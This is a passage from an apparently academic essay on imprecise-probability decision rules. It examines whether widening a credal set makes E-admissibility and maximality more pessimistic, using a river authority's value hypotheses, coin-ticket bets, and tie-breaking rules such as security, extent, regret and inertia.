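The ticket from the previous section pays 10 on heads. If the alternative is a certain 4 and the probability of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the ticket is worth at least 4.5, so only the ticket is permissible. If the interval widens to between 0.28 and 0.70, the ticket is worth between 2.8 and 7, so the agent may take either. When the alternative is a certain 6, only the 6 is permissible on the narrow interval, because the ticket is worth at most 5.5. On the wide interval the ticket could be worth 7, so the agent may take either. A worst-case agent would take the certain 6 on both intervals.

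Raising a pessimism parameter never switches the choice from c to f and sometimes switches it from f to c. Set-valued rules do not always determine a choice, so this definition can be interpreted in two ways, and width fails it on both. If a change from "only f" to "either" counts as a step towards c, then a change from "only c" to "either" counts as a step towards f. Widening the set can produce the second change, but raising a pessimism parameter never produces a step towards f. If only complete switches from "only f" to "only c" count, width never produces one, because widening the set never rules out f once it is permitted.

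The Hurwicz weight α passes this test. On the interval from 0.28 to 0.70, the ticket's Hurwicz score is 7 − 4.2α. As α rises, the agent switches from the ticket to the sure amount at about 0.24 if that amount is 6, and at about 0.71 if it is 4. Raising α further never makes the agent switch back.

Carranza Alarcón and Destercke call maximality more conservative than E-admissibility because it retains more options. "Conservative" here means cautious about ruling options out, which is different from preferring safe ones, so the word can make the charge of pessimism look more plausible than it is. In their treatment of a single label, the classifier predicts that the label applies if its probability is above 1/2 throughout the interval, predicts that it does not apply if the probability is below 1/2 throughout, and abstains if the interval contains 1/2. An interval from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a yes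 and one from 0.2 to 0.4 gives a no. Widening either interval to include 1/2 makes the classifier abstain, so the extra width favours neither answer.

### Adding the four value hypotheses in turn

The river authority's payoff table shows the same pattern with three options. Suppose the authority starts with u1 alone and then adds u2, u3 and u4 in that order.

| List | Worst-case choice | E-admissible, no mixtures | E-admissible, with mixtures | Maximal |
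|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | Build | Build | Build | Build |
| u1, u2 | Modify | Build, Modify | Build, Modify | Build, Modify |
| u1, u2, u3 | Modify | Build, Modify | Build, Modify | Build, Modify |
| u1, u2, u3, u4 | Leave | Build, Modify | Build, Modify, Leave | Build, Modify, Leave |

The worst-case rule drops Build at the second step and Modify at the fourth, and ends by choosing the constant option. The set-valued rules keep every option permissible throughout. Build stays permissible even after the authority admits u3, which gives Build a value of −20, because Build is still best under u1.

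Adding u3 does not change the permissible set, because u3 ranks Modify first, Modify was already permissible, and Leave still loses to Modify under all three hypotheses. Adding u4, which gives Modify a value of −8, makes Leave maximal, because Build does not beat Leave under u3 and Modify does not beat Leave under u4. This happens even though u4 gives Build a higher value than any other hypothesis does.

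The effect of widening depends on the starting set. In the table, widening eventually adds the constant option. Suppose instead that the authority begins with a single hypothesis that averages u3 and u4 equally. Build is then worth −4, Modify −3.5 and Leave 0, so the authority must leave the river alone. Adding u1 makes Build permissible under both rules and Modify permissible under maximality.

### When mixtures of members change the verdict

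With all four hypotheses on the list, E-admissibility permits Leave only if the list also includes mixtures. Leave is not best under any of the four alone, but it is best under the even mixture of u3 and u4. With weight t on u3 and 1 − t on u4, Build is worth 12 − 32t and Modify is worth 9t − 8. Both are negative when t is between 3/8 and 8/9, so Leave is best for any weight in that range.

The same thing happens in an example from Carranza Alarcón and Destercke. A classifier must say which of two labels apply, so there are four possible predictions, and a prediction scores only if it is completely right. The list has four distributions, which give the prediction "second label only" probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. This prediction is maximal, but it is never the most probable, so it is not E-admissible. An even mixture of the first and fourth distributions gives each of the four predictions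 a probability of 0.25. If the set includes that mixture, "second label only" ties for best and becomes E-admissible.

Filling a gap between existing members therefore widens the set for E-admissibility but, as the first section showed, not for maximality. Troffaes (2007), in *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice*, finds a related simplification for computing choices. When a rule compares options in pairs, an analyst needs to approximate only the extreme points of a credal set, the members that are not mixtures of others.

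E-admissibility depends on every member of the credal set. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove this in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* by constructing, for any distribution p, a decision problem in which the E-admissible options depend on whether p is in the set. For two states and a p that gives the first state a probability of 0.4, the options are 0.4 for certain, a bet that pays 1 in the first state, and a bet that pays 2/3 in the second. At p, all three have an expected value of 0.4. If the first state is more likely than that, the bet on it is worth more than 0.4, and if it is less likely, the bet on the second state is worth more than 0.4. The certain 0.4 is therefore E-admissible exactly when the set contains p. An agent whose set contains only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.5 must reject it, but may choose it after adding their even mixture, 0.4.

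Whether to admit mixtures of value hypotheses depends on what the list is for. If the authority is sure that either u3 or u4 is correct, their average is not another candidate for the correct hypothesis. But the authority may divide its confidence between them, and a mixture is a natural way to represent that. Leaving out all mixtures excludes every such compromise, even though the authority may have no grounds for choosing one set of weights over another. The choice of policy affects how Leave is evaluated, so the authority should say which policy it has adopted.

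### Two opposite bets and a certain payment

Changing the width of a credal set can change which options are maximal without changing which are E-admissible. The example from Schervish and colleagues shows this if we vary the width of its probability interval. Option A pays 1 if an event E occurs, B pays 1 if it does not, and C pays 0.4 for certain. The probability of E ranges from 0.5 − w to 0.5 + w.

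A and B each have a lower expectation of 0.5 − w. The worst-case rule therefore picks A or B when w is below 0.1 and C when w is above 0.1.

Under maximality, C is not permissible when w is below 0.1, because A beats C at every probability in the interval. At w = 0.1 the interval includes 0.4, where A is worth exactly as much as C, and 0.6, where B is worth as much as C. From w = 0.1 upward, neither A nor B beats C at every probability in the interval, so all three are permissible. Schervish and colleagues show that it matters whether the endpoint is included. If the probability of E can come as close as you like to 0.4 but cannot equal it, A still beats C at every admissible probability, and maximality rejects C. The worst-case rule treats the two cases alike, because the limiting value of A is 0.4 in both.

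E-admissibility never permits C, at any width, because one of the two bets is always worth at least 0.5.

| Half-width w | Worst-case choice | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | A or B | A, B | A, B |
| 0.1 | A, B or C | A, B, C | A, B |
| above 0.1 | C | A, B, C | A, B |

A critic could point out that C becomes permissible under maximality at the same width at which it ties for the worst-case choice, since both thresholds depend on whether a bet's lower expectation still exceeds 0.4. Above that width, however, the worst-case rule rejects A and B, and maximality does not. The coincidence also disappears if C pays 0.6. C is then the only permissible option under both E-admissibility and maximality while w is below 0.1, because neither bet's expectation reaches 0.6. From w = 0.1 upwards, A and B are also permissible under both rules, but the worst-case rule picks C at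 every width.

C is also maximal only if the agent cannot randomise. As the first section noted, a coin flip between the two bets beats C outright, whatever the width of the credal set. Seidenfeld and colleagues observe that the coin need not be fair, since any lottery that gives A a probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 beats C in both states.

They connect this with a theorem by the economist David Pearce. If an option is not best under any probability distribution, then some lottery over the other options is worth more in every state. Bet 5 in Troffaes's example is such an option. It yields 2.35 on either heads or tails, while a lottery that gives bet 2 with probability 1/5 and bet 3 with probability 4/5 is worth 2.4 on either. In both examples, maximality permits a constant option that E-admissibility rejects, and the agent could obtain a higher constant value by randomising.

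Whether lotteries are available depends on the problem. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* includes randomised options only if the analyst adds them explicitly, and calls leaving them out a modelling choice that suits health economics, where options often cannot be randomised. A health service that cannot assign treatments by lottery may therefore find C permissible under maximality once its evidence is imprecise enough. This is the best example for a critic of maximality, but it shows only that C becomes permissible alongside A and B.

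### Shifting and rescaling the hypotheses

Another argument against hidden pessimism applies when the set is a list of value hypotheses. Levi represents each permissible ranking of options and gambles by a utility function that is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. This means that for any positive number a_i and any number b_i, the function

v_i = a_i · u_i + b_i

represents the same value hypothesis as u_i. Each hypothesis can have its own a_i and b_i.

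Like the rescaling of u2 in the first section, these changes cannot affect maximality, or E-admissibility on a list without mixtures. Suppose the list includes a mixture that gives each u_i a weight w_i. After the changes, the mixture with weights proportional to w_i / a_i ranks the options the same way, because the factors a_i cancel and the b_i add the same amount to every option. If all weights are allowed, the adjusted weights are too, so the E-admissible options stay the same.

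For example, suppose every number under u4 is multiplied by 10, so that Build is worth 120 and Modify −80. An even mixture of u3 and the new u4 now ranks Build first, with a value of 50, instead of Leave. Leave still comes out best with weights of 10/11 on u3 and 1/11 on the new u4, where Build is worth about −7.3 and Modify about −6.4. Changing the units would therefore change the verdict of an authority that admitted only even mixtures, but not of one that admits all weights.

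The worst-case choice has no such protection. In the previous section, measuring everything relative to Build switched it from Leave to Build.

The same change of measure makes Build the constant option instead of Leave, but the permissible set is the same on both measures for every list. If widening the list moved these rules towards whichever option is constant, it would have to move them towards Leave on one measure and towards Build on the other, even though the verdicts are identical. A pessimism parameter would therefore have no consistent direction in which to move these rules.

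A similar argument works for probabilities if the agent values money at face value. Both set-valued rules depend only on the differences between options, so adding the same bet to every option changes nothing. Suppose the agent choosing between a certain 4 and the ticket on heads already owns an asset that pays 10 on tails. Taking the ticket now guarantees a total of 10. Taking the 4 leaves a total that depends on the coin, with an expected value between 7 and 11.2 if the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The worst-case rule picks the 4 without the asset and the ticket with it. E-admissibility and maximality permit both options in either case.

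A distribution added to the set need not favour a constant option. It does in the construction by Seidenfeld and colleagues, where a certain 0.4 becomes E-admissible as soon as the set includes one particular distribution. But an agent could equally face the same three options with the bet on the first state subtracted from each. The certain 0.4 then becomes a gamble that loses 0.6 in the first state and wins 0.4 in the second, and the bet on the first state becomes a constant 0. Adding the same distribution now makes the gamble permissible, where the agent previously had to reject it.

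### What an agent loses when more is permissible

A critic can accept all of this and reply that permission has practical consequences. A set-valued rule guides an agent through what it requires and prohibits, and a wider set can only weaken both. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), which studies honest reporting by forecasters who hold credal sets, finds that a credal set generally gives only a partial ordering of the options. A decision-maker who relies on the set alone therefore faces indecision.

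The river authority example shows the drawback of a wider set. When only u1 is on the list, the authority must build, and someone who wants the dam can insist that it does so. When all four hypotheses and their mixtures are on the list, the authority is permitted to leave the river alone. If it tends to leave rivers alone whenever nothing obliges it to act, adding u4 will stop the project, even if nobody has argued against the dam and even though the dam is a good idea according to u4. Only removing something from the list can restore the obligation to build, because adding a hypothesis never removes Leave from the permissible set.

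It matters who controls the list of hypotheses, because anyone who can add one can lift a prohibition. The added hypothesis only has to rank the prohibited option first; it does not have to be plausible or involve large numbers. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* warns that the worst-case rule can be too conservative when a credal set is broad or contains extreme members. An extreme member is also a problem for E-admissibility, but because it can make the rule too permissive. In Troffaes's example, maximality rejects none of the six bets at full width, so the agent gets no guidance.

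However, the loss of guidance doesn't favour inaction in general, because it can also permit a serious risk. Suppose the authority starts with u3 alone, under which it must modify the plan. Adding u1 makes Build permissible. If the authority builds large projects whenever it is permitted to, it will then build a dam whose value is −20 under one of the authority's hypotheses.

The reply therefore shows that width is an important choice, but not that it is a pessimistic one. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) argues that a rational response to ambiguity aims at robustness, not at avoiding ambiguity, and that robust choices may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. On his account, aversion to ambiguity appears when an agent is forced to satisfy those conditions anyway.

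Under E-admissibility and maximality, the width of the credal set determines how permissive the rule is. Whether a wider set makes the agent more cautious depends on how the agent chooses among the permissible options. An agent who takes the one with the best worst case, as Levi's security rule suggests, will respond to added width differently from an agent who takes the one with the highest upper expectation.

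## Tie-breaking rules and defaults inside the permissible set

An agent with several permissible options can take only one of them. Whatever selects that option is called a *tie-breaking rule*, even though the options need not be equally good. Neither E-admissibility nor maximality supplies such a rule, so two agents with the same credal set and the same permissible options can act differently.

### The river authority's choice

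Build and Modify are permissible when the authority admits only u1 and u2, and Leave becomes permissible too when it admits all four hypotheses and their mixtures. On the longer list, Build ranges from −20 to 12 and Modify from −8 to 7, while Leave stays at 0. Different tie-breaking rules lead to different actions:

| Tie-breaking rule | With u1 and u2 | With all four and mixtures |
|---|---|---|
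| Best worst case (security) | Modify | Leave |
| Best best case | Build | Build |
| Hurwicz | Build for α below 0.429, Modify above | Build for α below 0.294, Modify up to 0.467, Leave above |
| Equal weights | Modify | Modify |
| Fair pick | Build or Modify, 1/2 each | any action, 1/3 each |
| Keep Leave unless another action is better under every member | Build or Modify | Leave |

With all four hypotheses, Build's Hurwicz score is 12 − 32α and Modify's is 7 − 15α. Build scores higher until α reaches 5/17, or about 0.294, and Modify's score falls below 0 once α passes 7/15, or about 0.467. An authority with α = 0.6 modifies the plan on the short list and leaves the river alone on the long one, but one with α = 0.2 builds on both. Equal weights favor Modify over Build on both lists, with averages of 6 against 5.5 on the short list and 1.25 against 0.75 on the long one.

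Width determines how often the tie-breaking rule matters. Suppose an agent must choose between the ticket that pays 10 if a coin lands heads and a certain amount between 0 and 10. If the probability of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55, both options are permissible only when the certain amount is between 4.5 and 5.5, a tenth of the range. If the probability lies between 0.28 and 0.70, both are permissible for amounts between 2.8 and 7, or 42% of the range. Throughout that wider band, an agent who breaks ties by worst-case expected value takes the certain amount, and one who uses best-case expected value takes the ticket.

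### Taking the best worst case

Levi's security rule picks the E-admissible option with the best worst case, and under this rule width does work as a pessimism parameter. Suppose a constant option c, worth k, is E-admissible, so that c is best under some member m of the credal set. Every other option is then worth at most k under m, so its lower expectation is at most k. An E-admissible constant option therefore always has the best worst case, perhaps tied with another. Since widening the set never makes c impermissible, an agent who follows the security rule never has to give up c as the set grows. Widening can also make c E-admissible, as when the agent switches from the ticket to a certain 4.

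The critic is therefore right about agents who follow Levi's suggestion, but widening the credal set makes them more pessimistic only because they have adopted a second rule based on the worst case. Widening has the opposite effect on an agent who takes the permissible option with the highest upper expectation. It can raise the upper expectation of an uncertain option but not that of a constant one, so it can only move this agent away from constant options.

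An agent who takes the most secure maximal option is following the plain worst-case rule, because the worst-case choice is always maximal. Restricting the options to E-admissible ones first can change the choice. If the river authority admits all four hypotheses but no mixtures, Leave is not E-admissible, and the most secure remaining option is Modify, with a worst case of −8. If it also admits mixtures, Leave becomes E-admissible and is chosen instead.

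Like the worst-case rule, the security rule needs a common scale and a common zero for the value hypotheses. The ranking under equal weights depends on the units but not on the zeros. Multiplying every number under u4 by 10 raises Build's average to 27.75 and lowers Modify's to −16.75, so the authority builds. A tie-breaking rule can therefore introduce a comparison between hypotheses that nobody had to make when drawing up the list.

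### Scores, weights and degrees of support

Using a Hurwicz rule at the second step makes the weight on the worst case, α, explicit. With maximality, the first step again does not change the choice, because an option that beats another under every member of the credal set also has a higher Hurwicz score. With E-admissibility, the first step can exclude the option with the highest score. In the previous section's example, the agent can bet on an event E, bet against it, or take a certain 0.4, and each bet pays 1 if won. If the probability of E lies between 0.25 and 0.75 and α is 0.9, each bet scores 0.3, so the Hurwicz rule alone selects the certain 0.4. E-admissibility excludes that option, so an agent who applies the Hurwicz rule afterwards takes one of the bets.

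An agent could instead choose a reference distribution from the set and take the option that is best under it. The agent is then maximising expected utility under that distribution, so the option is always E-admissible. As long as the reference stays the same, widening the set represents more doubt but does not change the choice.

The result of equal weighting depends on how the authority divides up its list of value hypotheses, so equal weights are not a neutral reference. If the authority splits u4 into two versions that give the same values, the five entries give Build an average of 3 and Modify one of −0.6, so the authority builds. If it splits both u3 and u4 this way, the averages are about −0.83 for Build and −0.33 for Modify, so it leaves the river alone. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* raises the same problem for equal weights on probability distributions. It uses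 Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1. Spreading probability evenly over side lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that the side is at most 1/2, but spreading it evenly over face areas gives 1/4.

The essay also objects to weights based on intuition. If each distribution represents one way of weighing the evidence, and the agent cannot say which way is best, then it is unclear what a precise weight on each distribution would mean. Even if the agent would name a number when forced, that does not show that the agent believes it. This is a good reason not to replace the set with a single distribution, but it is a weaker objection to using weights only to break ties, because the authority can use them to reach a decision without claiming that they describe its beliefs.

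A reference distribution can also be combined with a worst-case rule. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) describes a criterion that the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed in 1952. It gives weight t to expected value under the reference distribution and 1 − t to the worst outcome, where t expresses how far the agent trusts the reference. Jansen and colleagues point out that this is the worst-case rule on a contaminated set, with 1 − t as the degree of contamination. If the river authority uses equal weights on the four hypotheses as its reference and the worst hypothesis in place of the worst outcome, Modify scores 1.25t − 8(1 − t), which is positive only if t is above about 0.865. Below that level the authority leaves the river alone, and Build never comes first.

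Jansen and colleagues propose breaking ties by the *extent* of each E-admissible option, which is the greatest distance between two distributions in the set under which that option is best. This measure does not depend on the worst case. In their example there are two states, and the first has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. A bet of 1 on the first state is best when that probability is between 0.5 and 0.8, so its extent is 0.3. A bet of 1 on the second state is best between 0.3 and 0.5, so its extent is 0.2. They suggest that an agent could therefore prefer the bet on the first state. If the set is thought of as a committee of experts, the extent measures how widely members can disagree while all recommending the same option.

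When extent breaks the tie, a wider set can move the agent either way. The ticket is better than a certain 4 if the probability of heads is above 0.4:

| Probability of heads | Extent of the ticket | Extent of the certain 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 to 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.12 | ticket |
| 0 to 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | certain 4 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | ticket |

Each interval contains the one before it, but the agent switches from the ticket to the certain amount and then back, so width is not a pessimism parameter under this rule.

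Extent can be a crude measure when there are many members, because it depends only on the direction in which an option's support stretches furthest. Suppose the authority measures the distance between two mixtures by the largest difference in the weight they give to any one hypothesis. Build is best under u1 and u4, and Modify is best under u2 and u3, so both have the greatest possible extent, 1. Leave has an extent of about 0.67, so the measure ranks it last but cannot separate the other two. Jansen and colleagues therefore recommend also using a second measure, based on the largest region of a standard shape that fits inside the set of distributions supporting an option. In their example, this measure is 0.15 for the bet on the first state and 0.1 for the bet on the second, which agrees with the extents.

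They also offer a way to readmit cautious options that E-admissibility excludes. A maximal option must do at least as well as each alternative under some distribution in the credal set, but that distribution can differ between alternatives. Their parameter ε limits how far apart these distributions can be, with 0 giving E-admissibility and a large enough value giving maximality. In the same example, the worst-case rule ranks a certain 0.4 equally with an option that pays 0.6 in the first state and 11/35 in the second, and neither is E-admissible. If distance is the sum of the differences in the two states' probabilities, the uneven option is admitted at an ε of 0.2 and the certain 0.4 only at 0.6, so the uneven option is closer to being best under a single distribution.

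### Limiting the number of options

A decision-maker may be able to examine a few options but not a long list. In *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) design rules that return at most k options, where the decision-maker sets k in advance. They measure the regret of keeping option a instead of b by the largest expected gain from exchanging a for b under any member of the credal set. With k = 1, their rule returns the option whose greatest regret against any alternative is smallest.

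For the river authority with all four hypotheses, the greatest regret is 21 for Build, 20 for Modify and 12 for Leave, so the regret rule picks Leave. With only u1 and u2, the figures are 4 for Build, 3 for Modify and 10 for Leave, so it picks Modify. The rule resembles the security rule, but it counts missed gains as well as losses. It chooses an uncertain option over a certain amount if the midpoint of the option's range is higher than that amount. In the ticket example above, it makes the same three choices as extent, taking the ticket, then the certain 4, then the ticket again.

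Nakharutai and colleagues prove that the single option their rule returns is always maximal. With a larger k, the shortlist contains at least one maximal option but may also contain options that are not maximal. Because the rule evaluates each shortlist as a whole, a shortlist of two need not contain the option that the rule would return alone. In one of their examples with five options, the best single choice is the fourth, but the best pair is the first and second. Limiting the size of the shortlist can also remove a compromise and keep the extremes. For the river authority, the best pair on the full list is Build and Leave, which excludes Modify. If the authority kept that pair, it could limit its regret at missing Modify to 7 by choosing Leave, whereas any other pair leaves a regret of at least 8.

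### Picking without a reason

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and can only pick when there are no such differences, as with identical tins on a supermarket shelf. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone separates picking from acting on a hunch and from using a formal lottery such as a coin toss, and argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification.

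Permissible options are not interchangeable. The river authority has reasons for and against Build and Modify that do not settle which is better, but it can still pick one. Suppose an agent picks each permissible option with equal probability. The agent takes the ticket with probability 1 when only the ticket is permissible, and with probability 0 when only the certain amount is. In both cases, widening the credal set until both options are permissible changes that probability to 1/2, so width makes this agent less decided but not more pessimistic.

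*Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that systematically randomising between options the agent cannot compare may lead to a *money pump*, a chain of decisions that loses money. Suppose an agent holds the ticket plus 0.1, and the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Someone offers a certain 4 in exchange, and keeping and exchanging are both permissible. If the agent accepts, the next offer is the ticket without the 0.1 in return for the 4, and again both choices are permissible. An agent who tosses a fair coin each time has a 1/4 chance of ending up with the original ticket but without the 0.1.

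The loss comes from treating the two decisions separately. *Randomization vs. Selection* finds that the agent can avoid the loss by selecting one of the incomparable options instead of randomising. An agent who always keeps what it has when an exchange is merely permissible never enters the chain. An agent who always prefers the ticket in such cases also avoids the loss, so consistency does not require caution.

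### Reasons other than expected value

*Should you go with your best guess?* recommends narrowing options by their total consequences only as far as there is reason to. An agent can choose among the remaining options on other grounds, such as side constraints, which are limits on what an agent may do even for a good result. Suppose the river authority has promised not to flood a village that the original plan would submerge. With all four hypotheses on the list, the authority can exclude Build because of its promise, without deciding whether u3 is more plausible than u1.

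The wider the set, the more influence such considerations have. If the authority admitted only u1, the first step would require Build, and a promise that counted only at the second step would have no effect. If it admits all four hypotheses, the promise can determine the choice. Whether this favours inaction depends on the consideration. Side constraints will often forbid a project and seldom require one, but the essay also mentions a duty to address ongoing moral atrocities, which could require action.

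This answers only part of the complaint that maximality permits too much. Andreas Mogensen compared donating to the Against Malaria Foundation with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Malaria nets may affect population growth, which in turn may affect natural resources, wild animals and technological progress. If an agent admits every plausible way of weighing these effects, maximality permits either donation. *Should you go with your best guess?* replies that the difficulty arises because the goal, improving total welfare over the long term, is so broad. For an ordinary goal, such as avoiding injury, no plausible distribution supports walking blindly into the road. The reply is sound for ordinary goals, but it implies that for the broadest ones, nearly all the guidance must come from outside the credal set.

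### Keeping a default

Many decisions have a *default option*, which the agent keeps unless another option is shown to be better. In the 1980s, the economist Truman Bewley modelled agents with sets of probabilities and assumed *inertia*, meaning that an agent leaves the status quo only for an alternative that is better under every distribution in the set.

When there are only two options, inertia is equivalent to a worst-case rule. Let d be the default and a the alternative, and let

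g(m) = V(a, m) − V(d, m)

be the gain from switching under member m. An agent who keeps d unless a is better under every member switches exactly when

g(m) > 0 for every m in M,

which holds exactly when the smallest gain is above 0. Keeping the default has a gain of 0 under every member. The agent is therefore applying the worst-case rule to gains over the default, with ties going to the default.

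The burden of proof can also lie on the default. An agent might take a unless d is better under every member. This agent keeps d exactly when

g(m) < 0 for every m in M,

which holds exactly when the largest gain is below 0. The agent is applying the best-case rule to gains over the default, with ties going to the alternative.

Suppose the authority considers only Build and Leave, with Leave as the default, and admits all four hypotheses. The gain from building ranges from −20 to 12. Under inertia, the authority leaves the river alone, because a single hypothesis against the dam is enough to stop it. Under the opposite burden of proof, it builds, because a single hypothesis in favor is enough. Adding hypotheses makes the authority less willing to build under the first rule and more willing under the second. The same width can therefore produce extreme caution or extreme boldness, depending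 on which option bears the burden of proof.

If the default is constant, gains over it differ from plain values only by a constant, so inertia gives the ordinary worst-case choice between the two options. If the default is uncertain, inertia can lead to the riskier choice. Suppose the agent holds the ticket and could exchange it for a certain 6. When the probability of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the 6 is better across the whole interval, so the agent makes the exchange. When the interval widens to between 0.28 and 0.70, the ticket could be worth as much as 7, so the agent keeps it. Widening the set has shifted the choice from the certain option to the uncertain one, which increasing a pessimism parameter can never do. Inertia favours whatever is already in place, and a critic who considers it pessimistic may be assuming that the default is safe.

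With three options, the authority's default matters even more. When all four hypotheses are on the list, none of the three actions beats another under every hypothesis, so under inertia the authority keeps whichever one is the default. When only u1 and u2 are on the list, the authority still keeps Build or Modify if either is the default, but Leave loses to both. If Leave is the default, the authority must abandon it and needs a further rule to choose between them. Applying the worst-case rule to gains selects Modify, whose smallest gain is 5, compared with 1 for Build.

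Inertia has an advantage when applied to a list of value hypotheses. The sign of a gain under a hypothesis does not depend on that hypothesis's units or zero, so the authority can check whether an alternative is better under every hypothesis without a common scale. It needs a common scale only if it must rank several alternatives that pass this test.

### How a caution axiom leads to the worst-case rule

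In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) formalize how pessimism can enter between a set of priors and a choice. Their agent has two rankings of the options. The first contains the preferences that the agent could convince others are right, and it may leave some pairs unranked. The second guides the agent's eventual choices, so it ranks every pair. Others must be unable to convince the agent that this second ranking is wrong, even if the agent cannot justify all of it to them.

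Given standard axioms, the first ranking is a unanimity ranking. It places f at least as high as g exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in a set. Gilboa and colleagues connect the two rankings by two conditions:

- **Consistency:** if f is at least as good as g in the first ranking, it is at least as good in the second.
- **Caution:** if an uncertain option is not at least as good as a constant option in the first ranking, the constant option is at least as good in the second.

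With some further axioms on the second ranking, they prove that these conditions hold exactly when the second ranking is the worst-case rule on the same set. For example, if the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, the ticket is worth at least 2.8 under every distribution, so by Consistency the agent ranks it at least as high as any guaranteed amount up to 2.8. For any guaranteed amount above 2.8, some distribution makes the ticket worth less, so by Caution the agent must rank that amount at least as high as the ticket. The ticket therefore has the same rank as a guaranteed 2.8, its lower expectation. The same argument works for any other option.

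The pessimism in this result comes from Caution, as reversing Caution shows. Suppose that whenever a constant option is not at least as good as an uncertain one in the first ranking, the uncertain option is at least as good as the constant one in the second. The same reasoning then makes the ticket equivalent to a certain 7, its upper expectation, even though the set is unchanged and Consistency still holds.

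Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as essential to their interpretation but Caution as much more demanding. Without Caution, a second ranking that keeps the worst-case form can use any smaller closed, convex set within the original one. For example, an agent whose first ranking uses the interval from 0.28 to 0.70 could choose using the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, which gives the ticket a value of 4. If the second ranking also satisfies the independence principle, the smaller set contains one distribution and the agent maximises expected utility. The width of the original set then limits which distributions the agent can use, but it doesn't make the agent pessimistic.

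They also consider a stronger condition, *Default to Certainty*, which requires the agent to strictly prefer the constant option when the first ranking does not support the uncertain one. With this tie-breaking rule, they derive the worst-case rule by assuming only that the second ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, without separately assuming that the agent likes to hedge between options.

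These results help both sides of the dispute. A critic can point out that Caution has no adjustable weight, so once an agent accepts it, only the width of the set can make the agent more or less cautious. A defender of set-valued rules can reply that neither E-admissibility nor maximality includes Caution, so an agent has to add it and can reasonably refuse to.

### Free information

Confining pessimism to the second step might avoid some of the problems of the worst-case rule. For example, an agent following that rule can value a decision less when it comes with free information. In a sequential example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, an option with free information is worth 0.05 under the worst-case rule but at least 0.15 under E-admissibility.

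Bets like those in the previous section can produce the same figures. Suppose that the probability of an event E lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and that someone tosses a fair coin that is independent of E. Let F be the event that either E occurs and the coin lands heads, or E does not occur and the coin lands tails. Whatever the probability p of E, the probability of F is

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

The agent can bet on F, bet against F, or take a certain 0.05. Each bet costs 0.35 and pays 1 if it wins. Before the agent sees the coin, each bet is worth exactly 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. The worst-case rule and E-admissibility both require the agent to bet.

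Now suppose the agent sees the coin for free before deciding. If it lands heads, F occurs exactly when E does, so F has probability p. If it lands tails, F has probability 1 − p. Either way, the probability of F now ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and each bet is worth between −0.10 and 0.40, so the worst-case rule selects the certain 0.05. An agent who foresees this will value the decision at 0.05 with a look at the coin and at 0.15 without one, and would pay almost 0.10 to avoid looking.

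E-admissibility excludes the certain 0.05 even after the agent has seen the coin. At every probability of F, one of the two bets is worth at least 0.15, so the certain amount is never best. Either bet alone could be worth as little as −0.10, but tossing another fair coin to choose between them is worth exactly 0.15 under every distribution. Levi's security rule does not change this result, because the two bets have the same worst case and E-admissibility has already excluded the certain amount.

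The improvement depends on both bets being available. If the agent can only bet on F or take the certain 0.05, the bet is the only E-admissible option before the coin toss. After the toss, the bet's value ranges from −0.10 to 0.40, so both options are E-admissible and the security rule selects 0.05. An agent who breaks ties by security then has the same reason to avoid free information as one who follows the worst-case rule throughout. Pessimistic tie-breaking improves on the worst-case rule only when the admissibility test has already removed the cautious option.

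### When adding an option changes the choice

Levi's two steps can also make an agent's choice depend on options the agent does not take. Let A again be the bet on E, B the bet against it, and C a certain 0.4, with the probability of E between 0.25 and 0.75. If only A and C are on offer, both are E-admissible, and security selects C because A's expected value could be as low as 0.25. If B is also on offer, E-admissibility excludes C and security leaves A and B tied, so the agent may take A.

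Levi discusses conditions for consistent choice that help to explain this. Property α requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed. Property γ requires that an option chosen from each of several menus is also chosen from their combined menu. Levi notes that E-admissibility satisfies α but not γ. For example, C is permissible alongside A alone and alongside B alone, but not alongside both. The worst-case rule also satisfies α, because it gives every option a fixed score. However, applying E-admissibility first and the worst-case rule second violates α, since A is among the options chosen from the menu of three but not from the menu of A and C.

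In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi argues that pairwise comparisons are not always enough to evaluate a choice. This supports part of the two-step rule. When B is available, C comes second at best under every distribution, so the agent has a new reason against C. But it is harder to explain why adding B should make A acceptable. A's worst case has not changed, and the agent previously rejected A in favour of C because of it.

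The river authority can run into the same problem if it admits all four hypotheses without mixtures. Suppose it can only modify the plan or leave the river alone. Leave is better under u4, so both actions are E-admissible, and the security rule selects Leave. If the original plan is also available, Leave is no longer best under any single hypothesis, and the security rule selects Modify. Someone who wants the modified dam could get it by keeping the original plan on the agenda, even though the authority will not choose that plan. Admitting mixtures removes the problem here because Leave is then E-admissible on both menus, but not in the case of A, B and C, where the set already contains all its mixtures.

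An agent can restore property α by replacing E-admissibility with maximality. C is then permissible on both menus, and the security rule selects it each time. But this combination is equivalent to the worst-case rule, so the agent again values the decision about F at only 0.05 when it comes with free information. Breaking ties by a fixed reference distribution avoids both problems, but the agent may have no reason to choose that distribution over the others.

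## What sets the width: evidence, attitude to risk or convention

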